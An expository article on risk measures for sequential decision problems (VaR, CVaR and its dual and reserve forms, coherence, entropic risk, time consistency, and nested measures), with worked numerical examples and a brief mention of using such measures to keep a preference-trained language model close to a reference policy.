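# Nested risk measures in sequential decisions, and risk ratios to a reference policy

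## Average cost, tail cost and conditional value-at-risk

A nested risk measure assigns one number to a plan that unfolds over several uncertain steps. The calculation works backward from the last step. At each step, it replaces the average of what may follow with a figure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The theory comes from mathematical finance and operations research, where one rare disaster can matter more than many ordinary years.

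Since 2025 the idea has also been applied to training language models. Developers often train a model further on answers that people preferred, while trying to keep the new model close to the old one. The sequential risk ratio is a proposal for measuring that closeness with a nested risk measure instead of an average. Whether a model that stays close in this sense will also avoid rare, high-cost behaviour depends on what a risk measure is and on what "close" means for two probability distributions. Both are easiest to understand in a problem with a single uncertain outcome.

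### Sequential decisions and expected cost

In a sequential decision problem, a decision-maker in some state picks an action, incurs a cost and moves at random to a new state. If the probabilities of the new state, called transitions, depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). In a warehouse, for example, the state is the stock on the shelves, the action is the size of the next order, customer demand makes the transition random, and the cost is storage plus lost sales.

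A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is one run from start to finish, and the total cost X is the sum of the costs along it. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The transition only appends that token to the text, so once the prompt is fixed, all the randomness comes from the policy.

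Many problems also involve a reference policy, π_ref, which is a fixed policy to compare a new one against. It might be the order rule that the warehouse used last year, or a language model before its preference training.

The usual objective is to find the policy with the lowest expected total cost, E[X]. *Controlled Markov Processes with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs* (Uğurlu, 2018) sets out the standard results. Under suitable assumptions, the best policy over a finite number of steps can depend only on the current state and the time, and over an infinite horizon it can use the same rule at every step. Dynamic programming finds such policies by solving the last step first and working backward. This works because the expected total cost is the current cost plus the expected cost of all later steps.

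Jiang and Powell (2017), in *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures*, name two settings in which an average may be a poor guide: heavy-tailed distributions, such as electricity prices, and rare events with a large impact, such as the breakdown of a valuable asset. As an example of the second, suppose plan A costs 10 for certain, while plan B costs nothing with probability 0.95 and 100 with probability 0.05. The expected cost of B is 5, half that of A, so the usual objective of minimizing expected cost favors B. That objective also treats B as equivalent to a plan that always costs exactly 5.

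### Value-at-risk and the tail average

Value-at-risk (VaR) is a common remedy and is widely used in finance. At level α, it is the smallest number z such that the cost is at most z with probability at least α. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) give 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the usual levels. At level 0.9, plan B has a VaR of 0 because it costs nothing 95% of the time.

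It would still count as having zero cost if the bad outcome cost a million instead of 100. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, makes the same criticism of constraints that specify only a probability of compliance, because the chosen probability does not show whether a breach would be an inconvenience or a disaster.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α addresses the complaint by averaging the cost over the worst 1−α share of outcomes. For plan B at level 0.9, the worst tenth of outcomes is made up of the 5% that cost 100 and another 5% that cost nothing, so the CVaR is 50. Plan A always costs 10, so its CVaR is 10 at every level.

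Plan B has a lump of probability at its VaR of 0. As Rockafellar explains, the correct tail includes just enough of that lump to bring the tail's total probability to 1−α. Many texts instead describe CVaR as the average cost given that the cost reaches the VaR. Every outcome of plan B reaches the VaR, so this definition gives the plain mean, 5, which is too low. Averaging only the costs strictly above the VaR gives 100, which is too high. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed distributions without lumps in their first paper and dealt with lumps in a sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

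At α = 0, the CVaR is the ordinary mean. For plan B, it rises with α as 5/(1−α) until α reaches 0.95, and stays at 100 from there on. Plan A becomes the better choice by this measure once α exceeds 0.5.

The second form of CVaR is a minimisation:

CVaR_α(X) = min over C of { C + E[max(0, X − C)] / (1 − α) }

C can be read as a reserve set aside in advance. The first term is the reserve, and the second is the expected overrun beyond it, multiplied by a penalty rate of 1/(1−α). As C rises, the first term grows at rate 1 and the second shrinks at rate P(X > C)/(1−α). These rates are equal where the chance of an overrun is 1−α, which is at the VaR. If X has positive probability of equalling the VaR, the second rate may instead jump from above 1 to below 1 at that point, but the minimum is still there. For plan B at level 0.9, the penalty rate is 10. For C between 0 and 100, the expression equals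 C + 10 × 0.05 × (100 − C), or 50 + 0.5C, which is smallest at C = 0, where it equals 50.

Rockafellar and Uryasev wanted this form for computation. The expression is convex in C, so any local minimum is a global one, and with sampled data their portfolio problem becomes a linear programme. They also proved that minimising VaR, CVaR or variance gives the same portfolio if every portfolio has normally distributed losses, α is at least 0.5 and the required return is a binding constraint. The choice of measure can change the result when the distribution is lopsided, like plan B's.

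### The dual form

The third form describes CVaR without mentioning a tail at all. Let P be the original distribution over outcomes. Suppose an adversary may redraw the probabilities, and wants the average cost to come out as high as possible. One rule limits the adversary: no outcome may become more than 1/(1−α) times as likely as it was under P. Then

CVaR_α(X) = max of E_Q[X], over all distributions Q with Q/P ≤ 1/(1−α) for every outcome.

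For plan B at level 0.9, the adversary can raise the probability of an outcome by at most a factor of 10. It raises the probability of the bad outcome from 0.05 to 0.5, so the probability of the harmless outcome falls from 0.95 to 0.5. The average cost under the new distribution is 0.5 × 100 = 50, which matches the tail average.

The match follows from the adversary's best move, which is to start with the costliest outcome, multiply its probability by the full factor, and continue to the next costliest until the new probabilities add up to 1. Since each of these probabilities is multiplied by 1/(1−α), the total reaches 1 exactly when the original probabilities add up to 1−α. All less costly outcomes get probability zero. The result is the worst 1−α share of P, rescaled to a full distribution, and its mean is the tail average. *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov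 Coherent Risk* (2021) gives the weights in closed form, with the full factor above the VaR and zero below it. An outcome exactly at the VaR gets the remaining probability. In plan B this is the harmless outcome, whose weight is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53.

So the same number has two readings. It is the average over the bad tail of a distribution that one trusts, and it is the worst average over a whole set of distributions when one does not quite trust P. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) applies the dual form to the total cost of an MDP. (That paper writes α for the share of outcomes in the tail, so its α = 0.1 is the level 0.9 here.)

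One consequence takes a single line. If Q makes no outcome more than 1/(1−α) times as likely as P does, then Q is one of the distributions available to the adversary, and so

E_Q[X] ≤ CVaR_α(X), with the CVaR computed under P.

The inequality holds for any cost X, including one that nobody considered when choosing Q. Let P be the distribution of trajectories under a reference policy and Q the distribution under a trained one. If training raises the likelihood of every trajectory by at most a given factor, the reference policy's tail cost at the corresponding level bounds the average cost after training. This bound is not guaranteed if Q exceeds the factor on even one very high-cost trajectory.

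The dual form can also handle errors in the probabilities. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) considers the case where true probabilities may be up to K times the estimated ones. For a single uncertain outcome, K multiplies the factor by which the dual form already lets probabilities increase, so the worst CVaR over all such errors is an ordinary CVaR with a tail share K times smaller. If the accident rate in plan B might be double the estimate, a cautious planner who works at level 0.9 should compute CVaR at level 0.95, which is 100. Computing CVaR at level 0.9 with the doubled accident rate of 0.10 gives the same result, because the worst tenth of outcomes all cost 100.

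### What a sensible risk measure should satisfy

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties and called any measure with all four "coherent". For a measure ρ applied to costs they are:

- Monotonicity: if X never costs more than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Translation: adding a certain cost c adds exactly c, so ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive factor.
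- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so putting two risks together never creates extra risk.

CVaR has all four properties. VaR lacks subadditivity, as three independent copies of plan B show. Each copy has a VaR of 0 at level 0.9. The chance that all three cost nothing is 0.95³, or about 0.857, which is below 0.9, so the VaR of the total is 100, while the separate VaRs sum to 0. The CVaR of the total is about 107, less than the separate CVaRs' sum of 150.

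If splitting a risk makes it look smaller, a firm can hide a dangerous position by dividing it among enough departments that each reports a VaR of zero. VaR can also be hard to minimize. Without subadditivity it is not convex, and Rockafellar and Uryasev point to earlier work in which VaR, as a function of the portfolio, had many local minima, so a search could easily stop at a bad one.

Another popular rule, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, violates monotonicity instead. A coin flip between a cost of 0 and a cost of 100 has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50, so its mean plus two standard deviations is 150. The rule therefore ranks the coin flip as worse than a certain cost of 100, although the flip can never cost more than 100.

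Jiang and Powell cite work which found that VaR is usually subadditive in practice, and they note that some people in finance and insurance think CVaR is too conservative. These arguments for VaR are reasonable for ordinary portfolios but weaker for a plan like B, in which all the harm lies beyond the chosen level.

Under mild technical conditions, every coherent risk measure has a dual form like CVaR's, as the highest average cost over some set of distributions. The measures differ only in the set. The result is the expected cost if the set contains only P, and the worst-case cost if it contains every distribution on the outcomes that P allows. CVaR lies between these two because its set contains the distributions that increase any probability, relative to P, by at most a fixed factor.

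### The entropic risk measure

A different way to stress high costs is to exponentiate them before averaging. The entropic risk measure is

(1/μ) log E[exp(μX)]

for a positive number μ. The exponential inflates large costs far more than small ones, and the logarithm brings the answer back into units of cost. For plan B with μ = 0.05, the bad outcome contributes 0.05 × e⁵, about 7.42, and the harmless one contributes 0.95. The logarithm of their sum is about 2.125, and dividing by 0.05 gives roughly 42.5. As μ shrinks toward zero the value falls to the mean, 5, and as μ grows it approaches 100. Plan A has a value of 10 whatever μ is, and it becomes the better plan once μ exceeds about 0.014.

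The entropic measure is not coherent in the original sense, because it fails positive homogeneity. Doubling the costs of plan B raises the value from 42.5 to about 140, more than three times as much. It is debatable whether this is a fault, since a loss twice as large may well be more than twice as bad. Rockafellar notes that this scaling property has been questioned and offers a looser definition of coherence without it, which the entropic measure satisfies.

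Its dual form makes a useful comparison with that of CVaR. The adversary may now choose any Q that gives no probability to outcomes impossible under P, but pays for moving away from P:

entropic value = max over Q of { E_Q[X] − (1/μ) KL(Q‖P) }

Here KL(Q‖P), the KL divergence, is the average under Q of the logarithm of Q/P. For plan B with μ = 0.05, the maximizing Q puts a probability of about 0.887 on the bad outcome. The average cost is then 88.7 and the penalty is 46.2, which leaves a difference of 42.5. The bad outcome is nearly 18 times as likely under this Q as under P, whereas CVaR at level 0.9 permits a factor of at most 10. A penalty on the average log ratio therefore sets no fixed limit on the ratio for any single outcome.

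### When the average is enough

The best-known theoretical case for averaging comes from expected-utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if minimising the expected value of some function of the cost, which need not be the cost itself. The function can be steep, so that a cost of 100 counts for much more than ten costs of 10, and a person with such a function may well choose plan A. Minimising the entropic measure is one example, since it is equivalent to minimising the average of exp(μX). In Rockafellar's view, the practical difficulty is predicting how a given function will shape the resulting distribution of costs.

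CVaR violates independence, one of the theory's consistency conditions, which requires that mixing the same extra gamble into two options should not change which is better. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that an outside event costs 100 regardless of the plan, and otherwise the plan runs as before. At level 0.9 both plans now have a CVaR of 100, so plan A has lost its earlier advantage. Yet the total chance of paying 100 is 10% with plan A and 14.5% with plan B. Someone who cares about disasters should care about that difference, so it counts against CVaR as a complete account of good decisions.

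The more practical argument for plain expected cost is that small independent risks average out. Over a thousand independent runs, plan B's total cost has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of about 690, while plan A's total is 10,000, so plan B is almost certain to cost less. Plan B is also better under CVaR if CVaR is applied to the total, where its value at level 0.9 is about 6,200. If CVaR is applied to each run separately and the results are added, plan B's figure is 50,000, far above plan A's 10,000. The preferred plan can therefore depend on where in a sequence CVaR is applied. Using CVaR over several steps raises the further problem that a plan which is best at the outset may stop being best along the way.

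The averaging argument holds only if the runs are independent, the decision-maker can survive the losses, and the decision is repeated. If the thousand runs share a cause, as with a thousand houses on one flood plain, the total cost is either 0 or 100,000, and repetition does not smooth it. If a single cost of 100 means bankruptcy, plan B has a 92% chance of bankrupting the decision-maker within fifty runs, after which there are no savings from later runs. Rockafellar says that expectations suit long-range operation, in which the ups and downs can safely cancel, whereas nobody would accept a building that meets its safety limit only on average.

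A defender of expected cost can reply to the point about ruin that if the bad outcome ends the business, 100 was the wrong cost to assign it, and the right number would make plan B's expected cost high enough to rule it out. That is correct, and the disagreement is then about whether anyone knows the right number. Plan B is worse on expected cost only if its bad outcome costs more than 200, but it is worse on CVaR at level 0.9 if that outcome costs more than 20. Suppose the bad outcome would really cost 300 but the planner estimates 100. A planner who uses expected cost then chooses plan B, which is wrong even by that standard, since the true mean is 15. A planner who uses CVaR rejects plan B, and would do so with any estimate above 20.

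If the bad outcome actually costs 30, minimizing CVaR at level 0.9 means paying 10 for protection against an expected loss of 1.50. Jiang and Powell describe a common compromise, a weighted mix of the expected cost and a tail measure, so that the tail alone does not determine the policy. With equal weights, plan B scores 27.5 and plan A is still better. With nine tenths of the weight on the expected cost, plan B scores 9.5 and is narrowly better.

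## Time consistency and why a plan can reverse itself

Suppose a planner faces a two-step problem. With probability 0.5 a fault develops, and otherwise the total cost is 0. If the fault develops, the planner chooses between a safe repair, which costs 30, and a gamble, which costs 100 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise. The planner compares plans by CVaR at level 0.9, the average cost in the worst tenth of outcomes.

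At the start, the plan to repair safely costs 30 in half of all runs, so every run in its worst tenth costs 30. The plan to gamble costs 100 in only 2.5% of runs. Its worst tenth is those runs plus another 7.5% that cost nothing, which average 25 together, so the planner intends to gamble. Once the fault has developed, however, the chance of a cost of 100 is 5%, as in plan B, and the gamble's CVaR is 50.

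| | CVaR from the start | CVaR once the fault has developed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe repair | 30 | 30 |
| Gamble | 25 | 50 |

So the planner chooses the gamble and then abandons it, even though the original plan already allowed for the fault and used the same costs and probabilities.

The plan reverses because the worst tenth of all runs differs from the worst tenth of the runs that reach the decision. Only half of all runs reach the decision, and the overall worst tenth falls within that half, where it makes up a fifth of the outcomes. The original plan therefore amounts to using level 0.8 at the decision point, and the gamble's CVaR at that level is 25. A planner who reaches the decision and still applies level 0.9 is using a stricter standard. With these probabilities, the reversal happens for any safe repair that costs between 25 and 50.

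The shift in standard can be much larger. In an example from Gagne and Dayan's *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), the planner reaches the decision with probability 0.1. With the paper's rewards turned into costs, one option costs 2 for certain, and the other costs 1 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1. The worst tenth of all runs is exactly the set of runs that reach the decision, so from the start the planner compares the options by their plain averages, 2 and 1.3, and chooses the risky one. At the decision point, CVaR at level 0.9 is 2 for the certain option and 4 for the risky one, so the planner switches to the certain option.

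A plan can also reverse from caution to risk. Suppose that runs without a fault cost 50 instead of 0, and that the safe repair costs 55. Seen from the start, the gamble's worst tenth consists of the 2.5% of all runs that cost 100 and another 7.5% that cost 50. Its CVaR is therefore 62.5, and the planner intends to choose the safe repair, whose CVaR is 55. If the fault develops, the gamble's CVaR is only 50, so the planner gambles instead.

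### Consistent rankings and consistent plans

"Time consistency" has two common meanings, one about how a measure ranks prospects and one about whether a planner keeps to a plan.

The ranking version compares two cost streams, X and Y, that are identical up to some later time. Suppose that, in every situation possible at that time, the remaining costs of X have a risk value no higher than those of Y. The measure is time-consistent if X's risk value at the start is also no higher than Y's. Haskell, Gupta and Shao (2024), in *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes*, attribute this definition to the operations researcher Andrzej Ruszczyński. CVaR violates it in the first example. The safe repair has the lower risk value if the fault develops, 30 against 50, and the two plans tie at 0 if it does not, yet the safe repair has the higher risk value at the start.

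The failure can occur even when there is no decision to make. In *Equivalence Between Time Consistency and Nested Formula*, Gérard, De Lara and Chancelier (2019) consider four equally likely outcomes, for which one prospect costs 3, 3, 2 and 1 and another costs 1, 3, 2 and 2. Halfway through, the observer learns whether the outcome is among the first two or the last two. At level 0.5, the CVaR of each pair is its larger cost, so both prospects have a value of 3 in the first case and 2 in the second. Their values at the start are 3 and 2.5. The prospects are therefore equal in every later situation but unequal at the start, so the later values do not determine the earlier ones. Gérard and colleagues prove more generally that even the weakest version of ranking consistency, which only requires ties to stay ties, holds exactly when the value now is a function of the earlier costs and the later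 values, which is how nested measures work.

Haskell and colleagues use "strong time consistency" for what Gérard and colleagues call "usual" time consistency. Gérard and colleagues reserve "strong" for a version that also lets the earlier costs differ. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016) also covers weaker notions, such as the requirement that a prospect certain to be acceptable later should be acceptable now. CVaR fails this requirement too. In the caution-to-risk example, with a limit of 60, the gamble is later within the limit whether or not the fault develops, but its value at the start is 62.5.

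Expected cost and worst-case cost both pass the ranking test. Uğurlu notes that, under a technical condition, they are the only coherent measures depending only on the distribution of total cost that do. The entropic risk measure is not coherent, but according to the survey it also passes. It averages exp(μX), and an average can be taken in stages. With μ = 0.05, the safe repair is better than the gamble both from the start (about 20 versus 31) and at the decision point (about 30 versus 42.5).

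According to *Time consistency of the mean-risk problem* (2018), a policy is time-consistent if and only if the planner will actually carry out the decisions planned for later. Shapiro and Ugurlu (2018), in *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs*, connect this idea to Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal policy to be optimal from whatever state the first decision leads to. Under the same risk measure, a plan can be consistent in one problem and inconsistent in another. If the safe repair in the first example cost 20, the CVaR planner would choose it at both times, so the plan would be consistent even though CVaR's rankings are not consistent in general.

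Consistent rankings do not guarantee consistent plans either. Shapiro and Ugurlu construct a problem with two equally likely situations, in each of which the planner picks an amount between 1 and 2. The cost is that amount in the first situation and four times that amount in the second. The lowest possible worst-case cost is 4. A plan that picks 2 in the first situation and 1 in the second also has a worst-case cost of 4, so it counts as optimal at the start, but it costs 1 more than necessary if the first situation arises. Nested CVaR at any level above 0.5 has the same defect here, because savings outside the tail do not change CVaR. The problem disappears if the optimal plan is unique, or if the measure falls whenever any possible cost falls. Solving the last step first also avoids it in practice, since that procedure picks the lowest-cost action in each situation separately.

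### The case for requiring consistency

The argument for a time-consistent measure has four premises:

1. At each later decision, the planner applies the same measure, at the same level, to the costs that are still possible.
2. If the measure is time-inconsistent, the resulting choice can differ from the planned one.
3. The planner then follows a course of action that looked worse at the start than another available course.
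4. A decision rule that predictably leads to this result is defective.

The reversal example proves the second premise. It also illustrates the third, because the planner who intends to gamble but then repairs safely has a CVaR of 30, measured from the start, when 25 was available.

A dealer could exploit the difference between 25 and 30. Suppose the planner starts with the plan to repair safely. The dealer offers to replace it with the gamble for a fee of 4, and the planner accepts, since 25 + 4 is less than 30. If the fault develops, the dealer offers to exchange the gamble for the safe repair for another 19, and the planner accepts again, since 30 + 19 is less than 50. The planner ends up paying 53 if the fault develops and 4 if it does not, compared with 30 and 0 without the trades.

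A planner who foresees the second trade will refuse the first. Foresight also matters if the planner can avoid the whole problem at the start by paying 28. A planner who will keep to the gamble should decline, because the gamble has a CVaR of 25. One who correctly predicts the reversal pays the 28. One who wrongly expects to gamble declines and then repairs safely, which has a CVaR of 30 from the start. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, make a similar criticism of some algorithms in distributional reinforcement learning, which learn the full distribution of future rewards or costs. If such an algorithm applies one fixed risk measure at every step, the resulting policy is optimal neither for the whole trajectory nor for a risk measure that is built up step by step.

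The first premise has two well-known objections. The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that someone whose preferences depart from expected utility has no reason to treat each decision as a fresh start, because such a person cares about how the risks in a plan combine, including risks already run. The even chance of having no fault helped make the gamble acceptable, and a planner who still counts it at the decision point will use level 0.8 and gamble as intended. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice", in which an agent adopts the best plan and carries it out because it is the plan. In either case, the planner follows the original plan even though the measure's rankings are inconsistent over time.

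But commitment may be expensive or unavailable. In the example, a binding contract to gamble is worth at most 5 at the start. If it costs 8, the CVaR of the gamble becomes 33 and the safe repair is better. Gagne and Dayan also note that preventing a reversal can require costly commitment. Simply resolving to gamble costs nothing, but the planner then has to accept a CVaR of 50 when 30 is available. In a firm, the manager who faces that choice may not be the one who made the plan. Commitment costs almost nothing for an automatic controller that executes a fixed table of actions, so the argument for consistency is weak in that case and much stronger for a controller that recomputes its plan at every step.

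One can also doubt that the judgement made at the start deserves special authority. A planner who finds a 5% chance of losing 100 intolerable when it is close might conclude that the original plan was the mistake. If that is right, the planner should have used a different standard from the start, which is hardly a defence of using CVaR in this way.

There is also a case for inconsistent objectives. Haskell and colleagues report the view that they are easier to specify and closer to what decision-makers mean by an acceptable final outcome. For example, a regulator may want the average total annual loss in the worst tenth of outcomes to stay below a limit. This requirement constrains the CVaR of the whole year's loss and does not restrict the risk as assessed in June.

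### Optimising static CVaR with a running total

A static risk measure applies once, to the total cost of the whole trajectory. Ordinary dynamic programming cannot minimise static CVaR, because the best action in a state may depend on how much the planner has already spent. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 how to get around this by adding one number to the state. Their method uses the reserve form of CVaR:

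min over π of CVaR_α(X) = min over C of { C + [min over π of E[max(0, X − C)]] / (1 − α) }

Both operations on the right are minimisations, so the planner may perform them in either order. For a fixed reserve C, the inner problem is to minimise the expected overrun. To do this step by step, the planner tracks the unspent reserve, C minus the costs so far. If it is negative when the run ends, its size is the overrun. Uğurlu restates the proof that the current state and the unspent reserve contain all the relevant history. Dynamic programming then finds the best policy for each C, and an outer search finds the best C.

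In the first example, the planner has spent nothing when the fault develops. With C = 30, the safe repair has no overrun and the gamble has an expected overrun of 0.05 × 70 = 3.5, so the safe repair is better and the whole expression equals 30. With C = 0, the expected overrun is 30 for the safe repair and 5 for the gamble, so the gamble is better and the expression equals 0 + 10 × 0.5 × 5 = 25. No other C gives a lower value, so the optimal policy starts with a reserve of 0 and gambles. As Uğurlu points out, once the reserve is gone the planner is minimising expected cost, which favours the gamble.

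This solves the optimisation problem but does not remove the inconsistency. The policy is optimal for a planner who keeps using the reserve chosen at the start. A planner who started over at the decision point would choose a new reserve of 30 and repair safely.

The method has two practical drawbacks: the unspent reserve is a continuous quantity that can range widely, and each risk level needs its own search over C. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) nevertheless builds on it, using the unspent reserve as the extra state in an algorithm for problems with unknown transition probabilities. Moghimi and Ku extend the approach to spectral risk measures, which are weighted mixtures of CVaRs at different levels and include the mix of mean and CVaR that some planners prefer. Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy and updating the function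 that serves as the reserve. They prove that the objective keeps improving from round to round, but not that it reaches the best possible value.

### Tracking a changing risk level

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proposed to track the risk level instead of the reserve. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so a computer can cover the range with a modest grid. They started from a theorem by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler, which is easiest to state with the tail share y = 1 − α. For a fixed policy, and leaving aside any immediate cost,

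CVaR with tail share y = max over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) × [CVaR of the remaining cost from s′ with tail share y ξ(s′)]

Here s′ runs over the possible next states, and ξ(s′) is the dual-form adversary's factor for s′, which is at most 1/y. Chow and colleagues interpret this as a budget that the adversary must divide along the trajectory, so it cannot force the worst outcome at every step. In the first example, the budget is a factor of 10. The adversary can use a factor of 2 to make the fault certain, which leaves a factor of 5 for the gamble. The tail share at the decision point is then 0.2, or level 0.8, and the value of the gamble is 25.

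The theorem explains how a committed planner's attitude to risk changes along the way. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) describes precommitted CVaR as a calculation that looks nested but whose level depends on the time and on past events. Chow and colleagues used the theorem to find policies. Their equation chooses the best action for each combination of state and tail share, assuming that the adversary then picks the worst factors for the next step. They claimed that the solution was optimal and that a single calculation gave the optimal policy for every starting level, a large advantage over the running-total method. Many later papers adopted the approach.

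Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the claim of optimality is false. Their counterexample uses rewards, which are subtracted from 100 here to turn them into costs. A run begins in state A or state B with equal probability. State B costs 90. In state A, the planner chooses between a certain cost of 100 and a risky option that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. At level 0.5, the plan with the certain cost has a CVaR of 100. Under the risky plan, the worst half of runs consists of the 20% of all runs that cost 150 and another 30% that cost 90, so the CVaR is 114. The best achievable value is therefore 100, but the equation gives 96.

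The adversary in this problem may give state A any probability from 0 to 1. Three of the possibilities show where the 96 comes from:

| Adversary's probability of state A | Risky option | Certain cost | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 114 | 94 | 94 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 60 |

A real planner has to commit to one option, and that option's CVaR is the highest number in its column, 114 or 100. In the equation, the planner sees the adversary's probability before choosing, so the adversary can get at most the highest number in the last column, 96. The equation wrongly swaps a minimum and a maximum. A finer grid of risk levels does not help, because 96 is the equation's exact solution.

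Hau and colleagues found that the same error undermined the optimality claims of several later algorithms, and that a similar decomposition for entropic value-at-risk fails even for a fixed policy. Pflug and Pichler's theorem remains correct for evaluating a fixed policy, because the adversary then has nothing to reveal. Moghimi and Ku use it this way, to describe the changing risk preferences of a policy found by other means. The running-total method is also unaffected, since it only swaps the order of two minimisations. A decomposition by risk level works for plain value-at-risk for the same reason.

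*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) examines, for deterministic policies, why the calculated value can be wrong for the policy that the algorithm returns. Translated into costs, the calculated value can fall below the policy's true CVaR but never exceeds it, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. In the paper's example, the starting tail share is 0.5, and the algorithm's policy takes action 2 in a certain state whenever the tracked share is at most 0.5. The tracked share there is 0.5, so the planner takes action 2. But the worst half of this policy's runs all pass through that state, which corresponds to a tracked share of 1, and at that share the policy prescribes a different action. The calculation therefore never considers the policy's actual worst half.

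Godbout and Durand also proved that even a repaired algorithm cannot always produce one policy that is optimal for every risk level. In the same problem, starting tail shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 require actions 2, 3 and 1 respectively, but the correct tracked share on arrival at the state is 0.5 in all three cases. A deterministic policy that depends only on the state and the tracked share must take the same action each time, so it is wrong for at least two of the three starting levels. They advise practitioners to train a separate policy for each risk level of interest, which the running-total method already requires.

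## Nested risk measures and their recursion

The CVaR planner in the fault example reversed its decision because it calculated its scores at the start and at the fault separately. A nested risk measure computes the earlier score from the later one, treating the value of each later situation as a cost one step earlier.

### One-step measures

The building block is a one-step conditional risk measure, ρ_t. It takes a cost that becomes known at time t+1 and returns a risk value for each situation possible at time t. In the fault example, CVaR at level 0.9 turns the gamble's cost into 50 if a fault has developed and 0 if it has not. The usual requirements are:

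- Monotonicity: if Z never costs more than W, then ρ_t(Z) ≤ ρ_t(W) in every situation at time t.
- Translation invariance: adding an amount K that the planner already knows at time t adds exactly K, so ρ_t(Z + K) = ρ_t(Z) + K.
- Normalisation: ρ_t(0) = 0.
- Convexity: for any weight w between 0 and 1, ρ_t(wZ + (1 − w)W) ≤ wρ_t(Z) + (1 − w)ρ_t(W).

*Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) describes monotonicity and translation invariance as the minimum that researchers expect of any risk measure. CVaR and the entropic measure meet all four requirements, while VaR fails convexity.

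Translation invariance is a stronger condition here than with a single uncertain outcome, because K may differ from one situation to the next. Together with monotonicity, it makes the value in each situation independent of what would have happened in the others, at least for bounded costs. *Time-Consistent Risk Measures for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2018) calls this the local property. Suppose two costs agree if a fault develops and differ by at most 70 if none does. Raising one of them by 70 only in the no-fault situation makes it at least as large as the other in every outcome, so by monotonicity its value at the fault is at least as high. But the increase at the fault was zero, so translation invariance leaves that value unchanged. The argument also works with the two costs swapped, so their values at the fault are equal.

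Machina's defence of planners who count risks already run amounts to rejecting the local property.

### Building the measure backward

Let C_t be the cost of step t, which may depend on where that step leads. For a problem with T steps, the nested measure is

ρ₀(C₀ + ρ₁(C₁ + … + ρ_{T−1}(C_{T−1}) … ))

A nested risk measure can also be computed recursively, starting with V_T = 0 and working backward by V_t = ρ_t(C_t + V_{t+1}). If the planner already knows C_t at time t, translation invariance allows C_t to be moved outside ρ_t, so the step becomes V_t = C_t + ρ_t(V_{t+1}). Many papers call nested risk measures "dynamic". Rojas and Lee (2025) point out in *Ergodic Risk Measures* that, strictly speaking, a dynamic risk measure is any sequence of risk measures over time and doesn't have to be nested or time-consistent.

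With CVaR at level 0.9 for every step, the fault example gives:

| | Value if a fault develops | Value if none does | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe repair | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Gamble | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The last column follows from the other two because a fault develops half the time. The worst tenth of first-step outcomes is therefore all faults, and the value at the start equals the value at the fault. The planner intends to repair safely and later does so. The dealer's first trade also fails, because the gamble plus a fee of 4 now scores 54 against 30.

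Nesting can sometimes favour the riskier option. In the variant where fault-free runs cost 50 and the safe repair costs 55, the gamble's later score is 50 whether or not a fault develops. Its nested CVaR at the start is therefore also 50, compared with 55 for the safe repair. Under static CVaR, the safe repair scored better at the start and the gamble scored better later. Under nested CVaR, the gamble scores better at both times, because the score at the start is calculated from the later scores.

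This holds in general because the one-step measures are monotone. Suppose two cost streams, X and Y, have the same costs before time s, and the value of X at time s is no higher than that of Y in every situation. Adding the same cost for step s−1 to both preserves this order, so by monotonicity of ρ_{s−1}, the value of X is also no higher at time s−1. Repeating the argument gives the same result at every earlier time, back to the start. The argument also holds if the earlier costs of X are lower, so nested measures also satisfy what Gérard and colleagues call strong time consistency.

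The argument does not rely on translation invariance, normalisation or convexity, so nested VaR is also time-consistent. It is not very prudent, however. At level 0.9, the gamble has a VaR of 0 both at the start and at the fault, so the planner favours the gamble at both points.

The mean plus two standard deviations is not monotone, and nesting does not fix this. In the earlier example of a coin flip that costs either 0 or 100, the nested rule still ranks the flip, before the result is known, as worse than a guaranteed cost of 100, even though neither result costs more than 100.

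Consistency also does not require a particular level. A planner could decide in advance to use level 0.8 at the fault and level 0.9 at the start. The gamble would then score 25 and the safe repair 30 at both times, so the planner would gamble as intended.

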